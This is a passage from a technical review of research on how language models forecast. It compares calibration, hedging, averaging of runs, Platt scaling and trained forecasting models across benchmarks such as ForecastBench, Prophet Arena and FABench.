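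Merrill and colleagues found the same contrast in the games. On yes/no questions, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45. To rule out the question format as the cause, they also took the stated quantiles for the four quantities that can fall and converted them into yes/no forecasts of whether each outcome would exceed the typical one. Pooled over all horizons, the correlation was +0.50 for the Brier score and −0.51 for the CRPS of the same forecasts.

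For measles, the researchers tried nine thresholds, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes. More capable models tended to do better at every one. The reversal in the CRPS must therefore come largely from thresholds higher than nearly all real outcomes. They recommend that forecasting benchmarks report a score such as CRPS alongside yes/no results, or at least test some very high thresholds.

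### Telling the model what the numbers are

Adding a general warning to the prompt, that "the current trend may or may not continue", did not reliably help. The correlation improved from −0.67 to −0.26 for house prices, but for COVID-19 (−0.60) and hyperinflation (−0.50) it stayed close to the results without the warning.

Naming the subject helped more, but not in every case. When the prompt gave the country and the start date, the COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. The correlation for house prices rose by 0.86, from negative to positive. But these prompts may have helped the models retrieve the actual outcomes, since the pandemic and the 2008 housing crash are well documented in their training data.

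A test on measles avoids most of that problem. The researchers said only that the numbers described a communicable disease, without naming the disease, the state or the year. With that description, the correlation rose from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks and from −0.45 to −0.27 at 16 weeks. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from forecasting numbers without knowing what they measure, which few people would ask a model to do.

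Hyperinflation is the exception, because naming it made no difference. The researchers asked four models what was happening in each country's economy at the time, and 46 of the 48 answers correctly identified the crisis. They conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it to their quantiles. The Brazilian transcript supports this, but the answers are weaker evidence, because a model could identify hyperinflation without being able to predict when it would end. Identifying it might even lead a model to extend the trend.

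### Objections and a later test

The choice of series is the most serious problem. Merrill and colleagues picked the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series because the growth trend was known to have broken, and they acknowledge that these series can't show how often models fail in practice. This selection penalises anyone who gave continued growth a fair chance. In the hospital example, suppose there really was a 40% chance of 10,000 cases and a 60% chance of 600. The trend-follower's expected CRPS would be 2,280, better than the cautious forecaster's 3,795. But if we looked only at the weeks that ended with 600 cases, the cautious forecaster would win every time.

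The measles data are better in this respect, because the researchers used every season with adequate records and at least a modest peak. But each series starts as cases begin to rise and runs through the peak and decline, so growth lasted in none of them. The games are the fairest test, and there the confidence interval only just excludes zero.

The tests on number series also kept reasoning effort to a minimum, but the evidence so far suggests that this matters little. In the games, the 11 models that did reason had a correlation of −0.56 at the longest horizon, although with so few models this could be due to chance. Three leading models that repeated part of the measles test with extended reasoning scored about the same at 16 and 20 weeks.

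Another objection is that the capability index also reflects a model's age and developer. In the games, adjusting for developer made the reversal stronger, and it also appeared among OpenAI's ten models alone (−0.80). The measles result is more fragile, since the correlation at 16 weeks weakens from −0.40 to −0.20 without the three Mistral models.

In *ForecastBench-Sim* (November 2026), Lee, Merrill and colleagues ran a redesigned version of the game test and did not reproduce the reversal. They tested 24 models, including several more capable than any in the May study. They replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60 and compared the stated quantiles with the whole spread of results, so the scores didn't depend on the luck of a single outcome. The correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.59 and was positive at every horizon. The longest horizon was 150 turns, shorter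 than in the May study, but that doesn't explain the difference, because the May study found a correlation of −0.36 at 150 turns.

The mix of questions might explain part of it. Counts of technologies and wonders made up 58% of the total error in the new test, and technology counts had already favoured capable models in May. The newer models may also be better. So much changed at once that nobody can yet tell which explanation is right. The claim that capability makes these forecasts worse now looks much less general than it did in May.

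The November study also included simulated epidemics, and this time the report gave the size of the population and how the disease spread. More capable models did better (+0.75), but only 7 of the 24 beat a forecast made by putting the report's numbers into the standard epidemic equations.

The distributions were poor despite the better rankings. In the games, the ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile should have contained 90% of the replayed results, but they contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model. No model beat a simple rule that added the changes seen in other games to the current value. At 150 turns, 56% of outcomes were above the stated 75th percentile, compared with the 25% expected from accurate distributions. When Lee and colleagues went back to the measles forecasts, they found that 82% of outcomes at 20 weeks were above the stated 75th percentile.

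## Forecasts of real events: do models exaggerate or hedge?

Many forecasting questions have only two possible answers, such as whether a central bank will hold its interest rate. A model that reported the mode would answer 0% or 100%, and one that hedged would stay too close to 50%. Researchers have found signs of both. Much of their disagreement comes from differences in how they obtained probabilities from the models and processed them afterwards.

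### Calling an outcome or stating its chance

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of asking about 100 events from Kalshi, a prediction market. Traders there buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies an 80% chance. Five models either stated a probability or answered yes or no ten times, with the share of yes answers serving as the probability. The stated probabilities had Brier scores between 0.165 and 0.196, while the shares of yes answers scored between 0.231 and 0.267, about the same as a constant forecast of 50% (0.25). As with the coin tosses earlier, a model asked for yes or no can reasonably give the more likely answer every time.

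Token probabilities had the same problem in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026), where models reasoned about a question and then answered yes or no. The 1,614 questions came from the prediction market Polymarket and the forecasting website Metaculus. The last column shows the score each model would have got by putting 100% on the answer it favoured.

| Model | Stated probability | Token probability | Favoured answer at 100% |
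|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.157 | 0.265 | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.232 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 | 0.222 | 0.228 |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so these token probabilities gave little information beyond the mode. The stated probabilities were much better, and the dispute about hedging mainly concerns them.

### Signs of caution

In Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, models see news summaries and current market prices before giving a probability. On markets that resolved Yes, the models' probabilities were mostly lower than the market's. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave a probability near 100%, even when traders were almost certain, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the market.

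Looking only at events that happened favours the forecaster who gave higher probabilities, even if they were too high. Suppose ten events each have an 80% chance and eight of them happen. A market that priced them all at 90% looks better on those eight than a model that said 80%, but the model has the better (lower) Brier score over all ten, 0.16 against 0.17. Across the whole benchmark, the market's calibration error was 0.069, compared with 0.042 for GPT-5 and 0.030 for OpenAI's o3, so some of the models' caution may have been justified.

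Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, make a stronger case that models hedge. At the investment firm Bridgewater, they built a forecasting system in which several copies of o3 search the news and forecast independently. In their experience, models often give about 60% to events that should get about 85%. They suspect RLHF causes this, but they didn't compare a model before and after it.

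Their two examples are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month, citing a historical rate of about 61%. The index did rise, but that doesn't show that 60% was too low. In the other, o3 forecast whether a 14-year-old swimming record would survive another month. It lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns". That explanation does describe hedging, but the month included the Paris Olympics, and the change worsened the Brier score by only 0.0005.

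### Pushing forecasts away from 50%

The better evidence comes from correcting the forecasts. Platt scaling, in the form that Alur and colleagues use, turns a forecast p into

p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a)

which raises the odds to the power a. With a = √3, or about 1.73, a 70% forecast has its odds raised from 2.3 to 4.3 and becomes about 81%. A 30% forecast becomes 19%, a 95% forecast becomes 99.4%, and 50% stays where it is. A coefficient below 1 would pull forecasts towards 50% instead.

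Moving a forecast from 70% to 81% improves its expected Brier score only if such events happen more than 75.5% of the time, the midpoint between the two. We can therefore test whether the original forecasts were too cautious by checking whether the correction improves their scores.

Alur and colleagues tested it on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws yes/no questions from prediction markets and public datasets. They compared the results with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

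| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Mean of ten runs after Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Median superforecaster | 0.1110 |

The correction helped more than the averaging did, but the researchers applied it to averages, and averaging can itself produce forecasts too close to 50%.

### What averaging does

Suppose a model says 90% in half of its runs and 50% in the other half. If the event happens, a single run scores 0.13 on average, while the mean forecast of 70% scores 0.09. The difference of 0.04 is the variance of the runs, and it would be the same if the event didn't happen. For n independent runs,

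expected Brier score of their average = (m − y)² + V / n

where m is the model's long-run mean forecast, V is the variance of its runs, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The gains level off because of the second term. Two runs give half of the possible improvement, five give 80% and ten give 90%. Alur and colleagues saw this pattern on 1,610 prediction-market questions, where the score improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly from five to 15. On ForecastBench, the improvement from 0.1182 to 0.1140 implies that repeated forecasts of the same question typically differed from their mean by about 7 percentage points.

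Averaging more runs does not reduce the first term, which is the error that all the runs share. This shared error made up most of the total in the estimation questions discussed earlier, so averaging helped little there.

The choice of average hardly mattered. The median and a mean without the highest and lowest forecasts both scored within 0.0002 of the ordinary mean. Asking a language model to combine the ten forecasts gave a worse score (0.1168) because the model gave too much weight to outliers. Asking it to pick the best forecast was worse still (0.1191). A version that looked for disagreements between the forecasts and searched for facts to settle them scored 0.1125.

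Dai and colleagues used greedy decoding for their single forecasts, so their results show what a user loses by taking only the model's default forecast. Averaging ten samples improved the Brier score from 0.158 to 0.143 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.157 to 0.151 for Llama-3.3-70B. Averaging three samples improved Claude Sonnet 4's score from 0.146 to 0.143.

Averaging runs also moves forecasts toward 50%. The mean's squared distance from 50% is smaller than the average squared distance of the individual runs, again by exactly the variance of the runs. This is an improvement if the runs differ only because of random errors, but it can go too far in two ways.

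When the right forecast is near 0% or 100%, a run has more room to err toward 50% than away from it. If the right forecast is 95%, a run can be at most 5 points too high but may be 30 points too low, so the average across runs tends to be below 95%.

The other arises when the runs find different evidence. Suppose an event starts at even odds. One run finds a poll that justifies 70%, and another finds an unrelated report that also justifies 70%. Someone who knew about both would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3, and forecast 84%, but the average of the two runs is still 70%. Platt scaling with a coefficient of 2 would raise that average to 84%, while a smaller coefficient suits evidence that partly overlaps. Jonathan Baron and colleagues described both effects in human forecasters in 2014. The coefficient of √3 comes from later work by Neyman and Roughgarden on combining experts, so it wasn't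 designed to undo RLHF.

The superforecasters' median forecasts on the same ForecastBench questions also improved when pushed away from 50%, with a best coefficient of 1.72. Superforecasters aren't trained with RLHF, so the need for a correction doesn't show that RLHF made the models hedge. The best coefficient for the AIA system was higher, at 2.27, even though copies of one model probably share more evidence than separate people do. This could mean that o3 itself hedges somewhat, but the direct test would be to correct single runs.

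### Corrections that backfire

A later paper, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to that test. It started from single forecasts by GPT-5.1 with news search, on ForecastBench questions published between May and July 2026. Platt scaling worsened their Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542, while averaging ten runs improved it to about 0.1417.

This result fits the idea that averaged forecasts need to be pushed toward 0% or 100% and single forecasts don't, but it isn't a clean test, because the model and the questions also changed. Platt scaling can flatten forecasts as well as sharpen them, so we can't tell from the worse score alone whether GPT-5.1's forecasts were too extreme or too close to 50%. The result does show that we can't count on the gain in the AIA report with another model and other questions.

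Dai and colleagues found that their models' stated forecasts were overconfident rather than hedged. They trained a correction on earlier questions that moved the forecasts closer to the observed frequencies by making them less extreme overall.

Their correction, the Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator, is a small language model that takes the question and the first forecast as input and returns a distribution over the event's probability. This distribution is built from beta distributions, which are curves between 0 and 1. Two such curves can both average 60% but have different spreads. The researchers trained the average on what happened and the spread on how much human forecasters disagreed. The calibrator improved Claude Sonnet 4's Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125.

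The width of the distribution predicted the forecast's error well, whereas models' stated confidence in their forecasts was mostly noise. The variance of repeated forecasts was a better guide to error than stated confidence but a worse one than width, which is a reason to keep the individual runs as well as their average.

Dai and colleagues also tried ordinary Platt scaling, which fits both a slope and a shift. On the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, it helped all four models in their main comparison. Qwen3-8B's score improved from 0.185 to 0.151, and the share of its forecasts on the right side of 50% rose from 75% to 82%. Stretching or flattening forecasts around 50% can't change which side they are on, so part of the models' error was a lean towards one answer rather than hedging or exaggeration.

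The same fitted correction failed on 3,208 questions from Kalshi. There it worsened Qwen3-32B's score from 0.238 to 0.251 and left Qwen3-8B's at 0.258.

### Model, prompt or question set?

Calibration varies widely between models. Prophet Arena gave 23 model versions the same information, and their calibration errors ranged from 0.030 for o3 to 0.165 for DeepSeek-R1. Hedging alone can't explain R1's Brier score of 0.303, because a forecaster that always answers 50% scores exactly 0.25. R1 must have been confidently wrong fairly often. Alur and colleagues used o3, the best-calibrated model, to illustrate hedging, although on Prophet Arena it could see the market price.

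Rewording the prompt made much less difference. Yang and colleagues tried a shorter prompt, a longer one and one rewritten by another model, and no model's Brier score changed by more than about 0.01. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging.

The information in the prompt matters more. Alur and colleagues ran their system on 64 live market questions with and without news search. With search it scored 0.100 (lower is better), slightly better than the market. Without search it scored 0.361, far worse than answering 50% every time. Its forecasts seemed too cautious with search but were much too extreme without it, though 64 questions is a small sample.

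Measured calibration also depends on the question set, as the failed correction on Kalshi shows. One reason may be that models lean towards Yes. This hurts calibration much more when most answers are No than when most are Yes, so the same model can look well calibrated on one set and poorly calibrated on another. Yang and colleagues concluded that models are overconfident in Yes. They asked separately for the probability of No, subtracted it from 100%, and averaged the result with the original forecast, which improved calibration for four of five models.

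Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, studied a similar lean in 16 models. They wrote 60 short scenarios, such as a student taking an exam, and asked separately for the chances of success and failure. Their score is

P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

in percentage points. It was positive for 14 models, by 4 to 17 points, and negative only for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the rate of success, every model simply repeated it.

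The formula doesn't support Cho and Koshiyama's interpretation of a positive score as optimism. The score is the sum of the probabilities given to success and failure, minus 100, so swapping the two probabilities doesn't change it. If both outcomes were equally likely, an optimist who gave success 80% and failure 20% would score zero. A positive score means that the model overstates the probability of whichever outcome the question names, which is similar to the lean towards Yes on Prophet Arena.

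On that reading, their comparison of base and post-trained models is still informative. Post-training lowered the score in all five pairs of Qwen models, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four pairs of Llama models, by 15 to 41 points. Two of the Llama base models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time, so those comparisons are rougher. Even so, post-training evidently doesn't push stated probabilities in a consistent direction. The score doesn't measure hedging or overconfidence, because the scenarios had no real outcomes and a pair of answers can add up to 100% whether it is 50/50 or 95/5.

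Hedging thus seems to occur only with some combinations of model, information and questions. It makes sense to correct forecasts only if the correction can be fitted to recent, resolved questions of the same kind, forecast by the same procedure. Averaging several runs is safer, because the Brier score of the averaged forecast can't be worse than the average score of the individual runs.

### Models trained to forecast

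Developers can also train a model on past questions with a proper scoring rule, as they do to calibrate confidence in answers. Dai and colleagues compared two models trained this way with the Qwen3 models from which they were trained. The reward for OpenForecaster-8B combined accuracy and the Brier score, while the reward for Future-as-a-label-32B was a logarithmic score. Each cell gives the Brier score and then the calibration error.

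| Model | Metaculus and Polymarket | Kalshi |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.185 / 0.164 | 0.258 / 0.116 |
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.157 / 0.084 | 0.244 / 0.093 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 / 0.111 | 0.238 / 0.097 |
| Future-as-a-label-32B | 0.137 / 0.046 | 0.258 / 0.159 |

On the first set, training roughly halved the calibration error, and Platt scaling then did not improve the larger model further (0.137 before scaling, 0.138 after). On Kalshi, however, the larger model did worse after training than before. As with Platt scaling, the benefits of training didn't always carry over from one set of questions to another.

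Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 writes related questions, such as ones about the opposite outcome and the other possible outcomes. GPT-5.1 forecasts them all, and the Qwen model receives the forecasts and the reasoning behind them. Training rewards the Qwen model for a good Brier score, consistent probabilities, and staying close to the original forecasts. The revisions lowered the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a 9.3% improvement. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7%.

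This method uses the token probability of "yes" as its final forecast. The token probabilities in Dai and colleagues' study were almost useless as forecasts, but those models had not been trained to make them match outcomes. A token probability can be a good forecast if the model is trained with a proper scoring rule applied directly to that probability.

### How accurate the forecasts are

Comparisons with people should distinguish a model's single answer from the output of a system that averages and adjusts many answers. On the 2024 ForecastBench questions, o3 alone scored 0.122, clearly worse than the superforecasters' 0.111. The complete AIA system scored 0.108, but its difference from the superforecasters was not statistically significant.

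Prediction markets were harder to beat. On the 1,610 market questions, which covered politics, economics and technology, the market scored 0.111, the AIA system 0.126 and o3 alone 0.132. A blend of about two-thirds market and one-third system scored 0.106, so the system's forecasts contained information that was missing from the market prices.

Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested newer models on 287 questions as of 1 July 2026. Their benchmark, FABench, lets models search news and web pages but is meant to exclude anything published after that date. Each model made one forecast per question, with no averaging or correction. Scores are on the Brier Index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), where always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

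GPT-6 Astra scored 58.4, equivalent to a Brier score of about 0.173, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 57.5, or about 0.181. Their calibration errors differed more, at 0.058 and 0.110. With only 287 questions, even a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts were spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have an error of about 0.06 by chance. GPT-6 Astra's error is therefore not evidence of miscalibration, but Opus 5.5's probably is. Calibration error counts both overconfidence and hedging, so we can't tell from it which one caused Opus 5.5's result.

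On the 54 questions with a matching Polymarket price, six models with search did about as well as the market, scoring between 1.8 index points below it and 2.7 above. Without search, every model scored below the market. For example, models without search gave a 60% to 83% chance that the Bank of Korea would hold its rate in July, extrapolating from a long run of holds. Models with search read about a split vote and rising inflation, and none gave a hold more than a 30% chance. The bank raised the rate.

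Search doesn't help when the published forecasts are wrong. Wang and colleagues asked models for the probability that Disney's live-action *Moana* would earn more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The film earned $43.1 million, but the models had put the probability between 72% and 99%, in line with industry forecasts, and had treated the few lower predictions as unlikely extremes.

### More than two outcomes

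A yes/no forecast reveals only one point of a forecaster's distribution. One of FABench's questions was whether the first estimate of UK economic growth for the second quarter of 2026 would exceed 0.6%. A bell curve centred on 0.7% with a standard deviation of 0.19 points gives that a 70% chance, and so does one centred on 1.0% with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. A forecaster with the second curve is far less certain about growth, but both forecasters would get the same yes/no score. FABench collected best estimates for its 167 numerical questions, but Wang and colleagues scored only the yes/no forecasts. The AIA system handles only yes/no questions.

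Questions with several named outcomes are a partial exception. Prophet Arena includes questions such as which team will win a championship, and models forecast all the listed outcomes in one reply. When exactly one outcome could occur, the probabilities added up to 100% in more than 99% of cases. The forecasts were therefore consistent, but this doesn't show they were accurate, since Yang and colleagues scored each outcome as a separate yes/no question.

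The probabilities were much less consistent with one another when Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.1 forecast each outcome in a separate request. Averaging ten runs reduced the inconsistency by 42%, while Platt scaling increased it by 28%. A sharpening correction can make inconsistent forecasts even less consistent. If a model gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, sharpening with a coefficient of 1.73 raises each to 67% and the total from 120% to 134%.

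Sharpening each outcome's probability separately can make a forecast that adds up to 100% stop doing so. For example, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to 77%. Raising all three to the power 1.73 and rescaling them together gives 62%, 26% and 13%, which add up to 100% apart from rounding. This moves probability onto the mode, so it helps only if the original distribution was too flat.

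The low coverage in QuantSightBench suggests that models are overconfident on numerical news questions. A model can therefore give reasonable probabilities for yes/no questions but ranges that are too narrow for numerical ones.
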